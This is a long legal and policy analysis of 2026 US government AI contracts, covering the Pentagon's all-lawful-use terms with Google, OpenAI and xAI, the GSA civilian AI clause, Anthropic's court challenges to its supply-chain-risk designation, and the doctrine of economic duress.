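Google signed a deal with the Pentagon on 27 April, while Google researchers were protesting against it. A spokesperson said the company had amended an existing contract, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The deal lets the Pentagon use Google's Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose".

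Google did not publish its terms, but reporters obtained some of them. The Next Web quotes a clause under which the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control". Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told The Information that such phrasing has no legal weight, although the clause looks stronger than OpenAI's original wording because it names the uses and does not refer to existing law. Google has told the Pentagon that it would rather not see these uses, but the Pentagon would not breach the contract by going ahead with them.

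The phrase "appropriate human oversight" is vague too. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute at New York University, pointed out that it doesn't necessarily require a person to intervene between identifying a target and ordering fire. The phrase may also qualify the words about surveillance, in which case Google has not even discouraged mass surveillance that a human supervises.

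The contract also denies Google any "right to control or veto" lawful operational decisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. If Congress or the Pentagon relaxes a rule, more purposes become lawful, and Google has no separate limit to enforce.

Google says it remains committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It seems to have acted on its reservations at least once. The Next Web cites a Bloomberg report that Google had dropped out of a Pentagon drone-swarm contest. Not bidding keeps a company out of a project, but it gives the company no control over how the Pentagon uses a model the Pentagon already has, and Google can bid next time.

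Much less is known about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reports that xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard before Hegseth met Anthropic, and relies on a defence official to confirm that the company signed. Neither side has published the contract. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff he assumed xAI would offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. His guess is poor evidence because he runs a competitor, but nothing public shows that xAI obtained any limit.

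Nolan reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to similar terms. Oracle (2026) describes its agreement as "for lawful use". The Pentagon's announcement also covers Reflection, another AI developer. An outsider who hasn't seen the contracts should assume that these companies imposed no restrictions beyond the law.

### Settling a dispute and stopping a breach

In practice the Pentagon interprets the law, acts on its interpretation and leaves the vendor to object afterwards. Tillipman thinks the main difference between the two companies' approaches is that Anthropic wanted limits it could enforce itself, while OpenAI tied its limits to legal authorities that the government interprets.

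The contractor's next step depends on the type of contract. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* explains that under the standard federal rules, a contractor usually has to keep working while a dispute is pending. Commercial contracts seldom require this. A contractor that stops work in protest risks breaching the contract and damaging the performance record that officials consult before awarding the next one. If the contractor wins the dispute, it usually gets money, months or years later.

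The Pentagon can also use "other transactions", which are agreements outside the main procurement rules. Anthropic's July 2025 award was one, and much of the reporting suggests that the newer deals are too. The parties to these agreements can design their own dispute procedure, which could include a right for the lab to suspend the service. A lab has that right only if it negotiated for it. OpenAI has not said which type of agreement it signed.

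OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but that would come only after the breach, and the Pentagon might not let a supplier leave. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready.

OpenAI therefore relies heavily on engineering. It keeps control of what it calls its safety stack, the filters and monitoring software around the model. It delivers the model only through the cloud, and security-cleared engineers and safety researchers work alongside the government's users. OpenAI says this lets it check for itself that nobody has crossed its red lines. If the system works as described, OpenAI can see and block a forbidden use as it happens. Anthropic could not do this, which is the best reason to believe OpenAI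 got the better deal.

Amodei disagreed, calling OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published and the court describes. He was writing about a rival on the day the Pentagon cut off his company, so his opinion needs independent support.

In a January memorandum, Hegseth told Pentagon officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thinks those constraints could include filters as well as contract terms. The contract extracts OpenAI has published do not establish whether a filter may block a lawful request. Altman told staff he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to accept them "even if our safety stack annoys them", which implies that OpenAI keeps its filters only as long as the Pentagon tolerates them.

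The cloud requirement has a narrower effect than OpenAI suggests, because a model in a data centre can still help to choose targets. Claude reportedly generated proposed targets in the Iran campaign through Palantir's Maven system. OpenAI's argument is about fully autonomous weapons, which it says would have to run the model on the device itself. A Google researcher who spoke to Nolan agreed that today's language models are too large and slow to fit inside something like a drone.

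Google gave up much of this technical control. It agreed to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request, and Bullock reads this as requiring Google to remove a safeguard that prevents a lawful use. More than 600 employees had warned in an open letter that Google's representatives could not know how the military used its models in classified work. This difference over filters may matter more than any difference in contract wording, because a filter can block a use that a contract only prohibits.

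### The civilian clause

Civilian agencies nearly got an all-lawful-uses term as well. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) circulated a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It would have required vendors to grant an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use their systems for "any lawful Government purpose", and would have overridden any conflicting vendor policy.

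Under the draft, an AI system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" on the basis of its vendor's discretionary policies. GSA added that vendors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A vendor could presumably have complied by switching off separate filters, but it is hard to see how it could have removed refusals trained into the model.

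GSA's June draft then pulled back from the broad licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). After another round of comments, GSA issued a final version as a "class deviation", a departure from its regulations that serves as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the changes without mentioning any return of the "any lawful" licence. The clause took effect on 19 October, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. GSA has not given dates for the rulemaking.

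The final clause still gives the government considerable power, since agencies can suspend use of a model at any time and test it for bias, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". It also imposes a modest safety duty on contractors, who must report within seven days any material change that significantly weakens a model's guardrails. The clause overrides a vendor's terms of service where the two conflict, according to the law firm Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A vendor's usage restrictions therefore appear to survive in civilian contracts unless they contradict something specific in the clause. But GSA could restore the March wording without going to Congress.

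Anthropic has meanwhile strengthened its position with civilian agencies. On 27 October GSA expanded its agreement with the company, giving agencies a 40 percent discount on usage with no minimum purchase, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026).

### Did the ultimatum change Anthropic's safety policy?

Anthropic published the major rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. Readers may conclude from the timing that the company gave way on safety in one document while making a show of resistance in another.

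Anthropic's new policy removes a requirement that could have made it pause alone. Anthropic mainly argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also observed that federal policy had turned towards competitiveness and that federal safety rules had made little progress.

Little besides the date connects the rewrite to the ultimatum. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to remove limits in its usage policy, so weakening the Responsible Scaling Policy did not meet his demand. Two days later Anthropic publicly refused that demand, which a company trying to placate him would be unlikely to do. The rewrite also needed board approval and consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic is unlikely to have completed both in the hours after the meeting.

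The Pentagon had been pressing Anthropic since the autumn, so the company may well have been worried about the contract while it drafted the policy, and this could have influenced the policy indirectly. Competition is still the better explanation, because it matches both the reason Anthropic gave and the promise it removed. The government probably mattered more because it had not set rules that bind every developer. Without such rules, a company that promises to stop alone puts itself at a disadvantage to its rivals.

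Google had loosened a published policy a year earlier. After employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, the company pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Nolan reports that Google removed the pledge from its public principles in February 2025. Google is only one other company, but its reversal shows that a lab could abandon a published limit on military work well before Hegseth threatened Anthropic.

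Google dropped its published pledge and later signed a permissive contract. Anthropic weakened its published policy but kept its contract limits. Judging what a lab has conceded therefore requires reading both its published policies and its contracts.

### The terms compared

The entries for OpenAI and Google rest on extracts from their contracts, and unpublished clauses could change the answers.

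| Supplier | Does it forbid a use that the law allows? | What if law or Pentagon policy changes? | Who decides a dispute? | Can the supplier see or stop a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (the two limits the Pentagon rejected) | Yes, for both surveillance and weapons | The bans stay the same | Anthropic wanted the power to enforce the limits itself | No. It cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or block a use |
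| OpenAI | Surveillance: probably, since the March amendment. Weapons: no, on the published wording | OpenAI says today's rules continue to apply, but most of the published wording does not fix a date | The Pentagon at first. Later remedies depend on unpublished terms | Probably, through its filters and cleared staff, if the Pentagon continues to accept them |
| Google | No. It only discourages the uses | The range of permitted uses changes with the law | The Pentagon. Google has no veto over lawful operations | Very little. It must help adjust its filters on request |
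| xAI | No published limit | Unknown, though "all lawful use" would normally follow the law | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Reflection | No published limit | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Vendors under GSA's civilian clause | Their own restrictions appear to survive unless they conflict with the clause | GSA can revise the clause for new contracts | Depends on the contract. The agency can suspend use at any time | Depends on the product and how the agency deploys it |

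## When a court strikes down the threat itself

Anthropic challenged its punishment in two courts and got opposite results. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the one exclusion that Lin had no power to review. Both courts started from the same law on when a government may use its buying power as a threat.

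### Limits on government threats

No company has a right to a government contract, but the Constitution limits officials' reasons for withholding one. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), a Texas state college had declined to renew a teacher's one-year contract after he publicly criticised its regents. The Supreme Court let his free-speech claim go ahead even though he had no tenure, because a government may not deny even an optional benefit to punish someone for using a constitutional right. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Court extended similar protection to independent contractors, in a case brought by a Kansas rubbish haulier who had criticised his county board. It left open whether a bidder with no existing government business has the same protection, so a lab seeking its first contract is in a less certain position than Anthropic was.

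The same principle covers an unconstitutional condition, where the government offers a benefit only to those who give up a right. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down Congress's requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV abroad adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Congress could decide what its money paid for, but it could not use the money to control what the groups said outside the funded programme.

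An all-lawful-uses term is probably permitted because it concerns how the Pentagon uses a model it has bought, whereas a clause forbidding Anthropic to campaign for AI regulation would not be. Lin decided the case on retaliation grounds and did not need to decide which terms are permitted, but she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose a vendor that agreed to its terms.

Officials sometimes put pressure on a speaker through other businesses. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission could not ban a book itself, but the Supreme Court treated the scheme as censorship. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court held unanimously that the gun-rights group could sue a New York regulator for allegedly pressing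 insurers to drop it as a client.

Hegseth's order to defence contractors closely resembles these cases. In its *Amicus curiae brief in support of plaintiffs' motion for summary judgment* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, cites *Bantam Books* and a later case about a sheriff who urged credit-card companies to cut off a website. Lin used *Vullo* for the narrower point that the government cannot avoid a free-speech claim by attacking a speaker's business relationships. She did not have to decide whether the boycott was coercion of that kind, because the government had conceded that no statute authorised it.

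The remaining limits concern how officials reach a decision. The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process usually requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond before it takes away a protected interest. Damage to a company's reputation counts only if the company also loses something it had a legal right to, such as the right to compete for contracts. The Administrative Procedure Act lets a court set aside a decision that exceeds the agency's powers or is "arbitrary and capricious", for example because the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave a reason that was not its real one. Judges defer to officials on national security, but they still expect a genuine explanation.

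### The two rulings compared

Lin reviewed the Section 3252 designation, Hegseth's order to contractors and the president's government-wide ban, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Section 4713 exclusion. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a Bot Mutiny news report that quotes the opinion at length.

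| Issue | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Did Anthropic meet the statutory definition of a risk? | No. Section 3252 concerns covert sabotage by an adversary | Yes. Section 4713 covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product, whatever the motive |
| Did officials act because of Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No. They acted because it refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a proper hearing? | No. The government owed it notice first | Yes. A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
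| Did the Pentagon deal properly with milder measures? | No. It only asserted that none would work | Yes. It could reasonably choose a clean break |
| Result | Unlawful | Upheld |

Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto" by insisting on its restrictions, and so met the definition in Section 3252. Lin disagreed. She read the definition's key words, "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert", as covering an adversary's hidden acts, not a supplier's open position on contract terms. In its 2012 instructions on the law, the Pentagon itself had described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Lin reasoned that if distrust were enough, any vendor that asked difficult questions could count as an adversary of the United States.

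Section 4713 refers to "any person" instead of an adversary, and its list of acts ends with "manipulate" instead of "subvert". The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to behave in certain ways, and that this could "deny" the Pentagon a function it wants. It accepted that the company's intentions were "noble" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic replied that it had no kill switch for a deployed model. The majority answered that the company shapes each new version and the Pentagon cannot keep using models "trapped in amber".

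Every AI company trains its models, which is a problem for this reading. OpenAI's models can also refuse requests, and OpenAI can change how they behave in the next version. The word "manipulate" therefore doesn't distinguish Anthropic from the suppliers that replaced it. The distinction has to rest on the Pentagon's prediction of what Anthropic would do, which the majority largely left to the Pentagon. The judges had indicated as much in May, in remarks that apply to any large language model. In Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas worries that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao calls the model "a fundamental black box".

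Lin used a three-part test for retaliation against speech. A company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway, not merely that it could have.

The government did not dispute the deterrent effect but argued that a contract negotiation involved no protected speech. Lin rejected this, relying on a 2018 Supreme Court decision that treated bargaining by public-sector unions as speech on matters of public concern. As evidence of motive, she cited the officials' statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and one reason for distrust given in Michael's memo was that the company had "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon.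 When she asked at the hearing whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

When the government acts as an employer or a customer, courts give it more freedom and weigh the speaker's rights against its practical needs, under a test named after *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). Lin held that this lenient test did not apply, because a customer cannot force other companies to boycott a supplier in their private dealings. She added that Anthropic would win even under that test, because the measures went far beyond what a fear of tampering could justify. A higher court that disagreed with her choice of test would still have to address this second finding.

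The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but it found no causal link between that advocacy and the exclusion. In its view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had rejected contract wording that officials considered essential.

Anthropic learned the factual basis for the Section 3252 designation only after it had sued. Lin thought earlier notice could have changed the outcome, because Michael's assessment depended on a mistake about the technology that Anthropic could have corrected. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which held that the Pentagon owed Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, notice and a chance to respond before labelling it a "Chinese military company".

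A month later, the D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon's need to move quickly justified excluding Anthropic before hearing from it. Anthropic also argued that the Pentagon had wrongly invoked the statute's exception for urgent cases, but the majority held that any such error was harmless. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting material on 19 March, the company had responded, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to change his mind. Because Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge", it could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped.

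That reasoning makes the hearing requirement easy to avoid. An agency can exclude a supplier first, hear and reject its objections later, and then cite the rejection as proof that the delay did no harm. Hegseth had publicly called his decision final on 27 February, so his refusal in June to reverse it is poor evidence of what he would have decided if he had heard Anthropic first. Lin, quoting the Hesai decision, declined to presume that an earlier hearing would have made no difference.

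Both statutes require a finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Lin found only boilerplate on this point in the Pentagon's papers. The Pentagon could have used the normal process to stop buying Claude, with Anthropic's help, and ordinary procurement rules already restrict the use of risky subcontractors. Lin also found the stated reasons were a pretext. Michael's analysis was dated one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

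The D.C. Circuit majority was satisfied with much less explanation. It accepted that Hegseth had chosen "a clean break" over the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining how each contractor used Claude. That is a sensible reason, and a large customer might well reach the same view. The two courts were applying similar statutory wording, so they differed mainly in how much they expected the Pentagon to show.

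### Judge Henderson's dissent

At the hearing in May, Karen LeCraft Henderson, the third judge on the D.C. Circuit panel, had said, "I do not see any evidence of maliciousness," and called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach by the department", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

According to Bot Mutiny, Henderson's dissent begins with the words around "manipulate", which the statute lists after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She argued that a general word at the end of such a list takes its meaning from the words before it, so "manipulate" covers only acts that are intentionally subversive and deceptive. Anthropic had done nothing of the kind, since it had told the Pentagon which uses it would not allow and had put those limits in the contract.

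She added that, under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". A power that Congress created to keep dangerous products out of government systems would become a way to win disputes over contract terms. She concluded that Congress did not mean the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

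The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the case wrongly says Henderson thought Anthropic fell within the definition of a supply-chain risk. She disagreed with the majority because she thought Anthropic did not.

Henderson's reading is stronger, because it gives "manipulate" some limit while still leaving the statute broader than Section 3252. On the majority's reading, it is hard to name an AI supplier that the Pentagon could not exclude. Some of Congress's wording does support the majority. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which also includes extracting data, something a supplier might do without ill will. It also wrote "any person" in 2018, when it already had a statute that said "adversary". But sabotage, malicious code and data theft are all things a supplier would normally hide, and a contract restriction is not hidden. Frazier (2026), in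 *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words indicate which threats it had in mind.

### Why both rulings can stand

The rulings concern separate decisions made under different statutes. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority to review exclusions under Section 4713, so Lin could not set aside the exclusion made under that section. Appeals from Lin's court go to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, so a D.C. Circuit decision does not bind her. The D.C. majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions about the narrower definition in Section 3252.

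The rulings are harder to reconcile on speech. The Pentagon took its reasons for both measures largely from Michael's memo, and the two courts drew opposite conclusions about what had motivated the memo. No higher court has settled the point.

Under Lin's ruling, the Section 3252 designation has no effect, the contractor boycott is unlawful, and the agencies that cut Anthropic off on the president's instructions had no authority to do so. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she found that some agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had taken only interim steps. The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves the Pentagon's exclusion in force. MeriTalk reported in April that this exclusion prevents contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts.

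A future defence secretary with a similar grievance would have good reason to use Section 4713 alone. Its definition is looser, and challenges to it can go only to a court that has already approved its use against an American company over a contract dispute.

Lin's ruling could also be reversed on appeal. The government appealed her March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April, and both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit. The Ninth Circuit has recently been somewhat reluctant to infer retaliation from hostile remarks. In a 2026 case brought by a federal employees' union, it upheld a presidential order despite such remarks in a sheet of talking points, because the order had a legitimate basis in national security. Lin reasoned that Anthropic's case was different because the hostile language about the company was in the orders themselves.

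### Refusing a term and arguing for it

On speech, the courts disagree about whether Anthropic's refusal can be separated from its public argument for refusing. One way to test this is to imagine a company that accepted the Pentagon's term but kept criticising its AI policy, and another that refused the term but never mentioned it in public.

An outspoken company that signed would probably have been safe. In his ultimatum, Hegseth demanded acceptance of a contract term, not silence. Anthropic had campaigned on AI safety for years while receiving a security clearance and a large award. OpenAI signed, announced its own red lines and kept its contract, though it publicly defended the deal rather than attacking the Pentagon. This evidence supports the D.C. Circuit majority.

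A company that refused but made no public statement is a harder case. The government told Lin that the Pentagon "still would have assessed the same risk" if Anthropic had stayed silent. Lin was not persuaded, because Anthropic's two limits had been in place for years without raising security concerns, and officials mentioned supply-chain risk only after the dispute was in the news. She also noted that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal, but this timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hegseth had already set the deadline for that day.

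Lin's reasoning is also open to doubt where she treated the government's argument about secret changes to Claude as a concession that signing would not have saved Anthropic. The government's lawyers made that argument months later, so it is weak evidence of what Hegseth would have done in February.

Most likely, the Pentagon acted because of the refusal, and the government went as far as it did because of the publicity. A company that refused quietly would have lost its Pentagon business and might have faced a formal exclusion. It is much less likely that the president would have denounced it as "radical left" or that Hegseth would have ordered every military contractor to abandon it. The legal test is whether officials would have taken the same action without the speech, so the answer can differ from one measure to another. Lin considered the measures together, as the government agreed she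 should, while the D.C. Circuit had only the narrowest of them before it.

Some conflict remains because Lin also condemned the Section 3252 designation, which Hegseth signed on the same day as the exclusion the D.C. Circuit upheld.

A workable rule would let the government stop buying from a company that refuses its terms, however much the company argues in public, but would require evidence unrelated to that argument before the government did anything more. Always treating a refusal as a separate and sufficient cause would let officials punish any supplier that argued in public, provided they mentioned the contract in their paperwork. But if public argument always protected a refusal, every supplier would argue publicly before negotiating to gain that protection.

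Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. He agrees with her that the government cannot end a court's review by invoking "national security". His point about uncertainty is a good argument for replacing Anthropic, and perhaps for keeping it out of subcontracts on sensitive systems, but not for the contractor boycott or a ban at the housing finance agency.

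The same protection for speech would apply to a lab that opposed safety rules. If a later administration demanded outside audits and blacklisted a company for campaigning against them, the company could bring the same retaliation claim. Under the D.C. Circuit majority's reasoning, the government could again answer that officials acted because the company refused an essential term.

### The petition for rehearing

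On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to have either the same three judges or the full court reconsider the decision. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the petition argues the majority read the statute to give the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also says that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress had required, and that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court precedent, the D.C. Circuit's own earlier cases and Lin's ruling.

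A week later, a group of Catholic theologians and former national security officials, including Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, urged the full court to take the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Courts grant few such requests, but Morse expected this one to succeed. It was still pending on 20 November.

If the full court adopted Henderson's reading of "manipulate", it would overturn the exclusion and might not decide the speech question, since judges usually avoid a constitutional issue when a statute settles the case. That would help Anthropic, but it would be less useful to a lab that faced a different kind of threat under a statute with different wording.

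### What a win gives

Lin first ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, when she issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts while a case continues. It restored the position before the president's post on 27 February. China Daily's *Court rebuffs Anthropic in AI battle with Pentagon* (2026) reported that the government then had to remove the label. But Lin expressly left officials free to take any lawful action they could have taken on that date. The Pentagon could still decline to renew a contract, prefer a rival or insist on its all-lawful-uses term.

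A company can also lose a lot while it waits for a ruling. When the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the Section 4713 exclusion, the judges said the case raised "novel and difficult questions", including what counts as a supply-chain risk, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The panel, which included Henderson, left those questions undecided and ruled only that the exclusion should continue in the meantime, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) records. The final ruling came more than five months later, when the Pentagon had nearly finished moving its classified work to other suppliers. Even if Anthropic wins the rehearing, no judge is likely to make the Pentagon move that work back.

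A successful challenge therefore helps a company most by protecting its business outside the disputed contract. Lin's injunction protected Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and contractors, which made refusing the Pentagon's demand affordable, at least for a company with enough money and other customers to fight two lawsuits at once.

None of this would have helped a lab that had given in. If Anthropic had signed on 27 February, Hegseth would presumably not have designated it, so the company would have had no designation to challenge. The contract would have remained valid even if a court had later found, in another case, that such threats were illegal. Law firms that settled with the White House in 2025 were in much the same position when rivals that had refused won in court.

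The same is true of the companies that accepted all-lawful-uses terms in 2026. Lin ruled on what the government did to Anthropic. She did not rule on those companies' contracts or strike down Hegseth's January order, which put the wording into them.

A court can sometimes strike down the promise along with the threat. If the promise gives up a constitutional right, as the anti-prostitution pledge did in the 2013 case, a judge can bar the government from enforcing it. This might free a lab that had promised not to criticise the Pentagon, but probably not one that had promised to allow all lawful uses of its model, because that promise concerns a product rather than the lab's speech. The second lab would have to challenge its promise under contract law, where the illegality of the threat would be useful evidence but would not decide the case.

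## Whether a lab could cancel a deal by pleading economic duress

Suppose a lab in Anthropic's position had received the ultimatum of 24 February 2026, had not publicly refused, and had signed the all-lawful-uses term at 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it then sued to cancel the deal, it would have no designation to challenge, so it would have to argue that it signed under economic duress.

The lab would have a serious argument but would probably lose. US courts rarely cancel agreements that officials obtained by improper threats, and the parties that win tend to be small contractors that the government had brought close to ruin.

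### Threats and offers

Any customer can put pressure on a supplier by saying it will buy elsewhere, so the lab has to show that the Pentagon did something worse. Philosophers usually distinguish threats from offers by comparing each with a baseline, the situation the recipient would be in without the proposal. A threat would leave the recipient worse off than the baseline if he refuses, and an offer would leave him better off if he accepts. People who choose different baselines can disagree about whether the same ultimatum was a threat.

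The modern debate began with Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his account, in which A coerces B if A, to keep B from making some choice, credibly says he will make it less attractive, and B avoids it partly for that reason. Hegseth's ultimatum fits, since he attached a penalty to refusal and the lab signed to avoid it. But a customer who says he will end a contract unless the supplier accepts a new term may fit too, depending on whether the contract is part of the baseline against which the supplier's choices are compared.

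*Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* retells Nozick's example of a drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20, but one day says he will sell it only if the addict also performs an unpleasant task. Morally, the supplier ought not to sell the drug at all. Nozick still counts the proposal as a threat, because the addict expects the usual sale and would much prefer it to the new terms.

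If the lab's baseline is what it expected, the Pentagon threatened it merely by refusing to go on buying under the old restrictions. Harry Frankfurt, another philosopher, thought this kind of baseline unreliable. *Coercion* (2026), an ethics handout, explains that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they were, but is only making them a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", roughly what the person would face if the proposer contributed nothing. Without the Pentagon, the lab would have no Pentagon contract, so the Pentagon does not threaten it by ending one. But defence companies would still be using the lab's model in their own offices, so an order that drives those companies away is a threat.

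Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) used a moral baseline, based on what the recipient has a right to expect. He also accepted that different baselines suit different questions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*. For a court deciding whether to enforce a contract, the natural question is what the Pentagon owed the lab. The Pentagon had no duty to give the lab another contract, but it did have a duty not to blacklist the lab unlawfully. If blacklisting the lab would have been lawful, however, the Pentagon's promise not to do so in return for a signature starts to look like an offer rather than a threat.

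The choice of baseline can therefore decide the case. On the expected baseline, the lab was threatened even if the Pentagon only meant to stop buying. On Frankfurt's baseline, the answer depends on whether the Pentagon would have harmed the lab's business with others. On Wertheimer's, it depends largely on whether the designation was lawful. American contract law is closest to Wertheimer, because a judge will ask whether the threat was improper as well as whether it hurt the lab.

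### The American rule

The usual starting point is the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), a summary of American contract law by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and judges. Courts often follow it, though it is not a statute. Under section 175, a party can cancel a contract if the other side's improper threat induced it to agree and left it no reasonable alternative.

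Kiener (2026) notes that the Restatement deals with physical compulsion separately, in section 174. If someone seizes a person's hand and forces it to sign, that person has agreed to nothing and there is no contract. A threatened person does choose, though between bad options, so the contract is voidable, meaning it stays in force unless he cancels it.

According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Duress by Threat* (2016), the test for inducement is subjective, so an unusually timid person can rely on a threat that would not have swayed anyone else. But fear alone isn't enough, so a buyer who gives in to a supplier's demand for more money has no claim if he could have bought identical goods from someone else.

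Section 176 defines an improper threat. Some threats always qualify, including threats to commit a crime or a civil wrong, to have someone prosecuted, or to breach the duty of good faith and fair dealing under an existing contract with the recipient. Others qualify only if the resulting deal is unfair and at least one of three conditions is met: the threatened act would harm the recipient without much benefit to the person making the threat, earlier unfair dealing made the threat more effective, or the threat was otherwise a use of power for illegitimate ends. The lab would argue that the last condition covers an official who uses a security power to win a contract term.

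The standard classroom example of economic duress is the New York Court of Appeals' *Austin Instrument v. Loral Corp.* (1971). Loral had a $6 million Navy contract to build radar sets and bought 23 of the gear parts from Austin. When Loral won a second Navy contract in 1966, Austin demanded the order for all 40 gear parts on the new job and higher prices on the old one, even for parts already delivered. Then it stopped deliveries. Loral asked all ten gear manufacturers on its approved list for help, found that none could deliver in time, and gave in. It waited until July 1967, three days after Austin's final delivery, to ask for the extra money back, about $22,250.

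Loral won by four votes to three. Suing Austin for breach of contract instead of agreeing would not have supplied the gears, and Loral faced damages for late delivery and the possible loss of future Navy work. The majority also excused Loral's year of delay, because Austin could have stopped deliveries again at any time. The dissenters thought the lower courts were entitled to find that Loral had other options. Loral had admitted that a trade registry listed many more suppliers, which it had not approached.

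The case helps the lab, since the court accepted that a company may reasonably fear for its future business with the government and that a remedy may come too late. But Austin was threatening to break its promise to deliver the gears at a fixed price. Nothing suggests that the Pentagon had promised to accept the lab's restrictions in its next contract.

### Lawful threats in English law

English judges are more reluctant to cancel a deal when the threat behind it was to do something lawful, as in the UK Supreme Court case *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021). Times Travel, a Birmingham travel agent, earned almost all its income from selling tickets for the airline, the only one flying direct between Britain and Pakistan. Travel agents were claiming unpaid commission from the airline. In September 2012 the airline gave lawful notice to end the agency,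 cut Times Travel's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60, and offered a new contract if the agent gave up its past claims. Times Travel signed, and later tried to cancel the contract.

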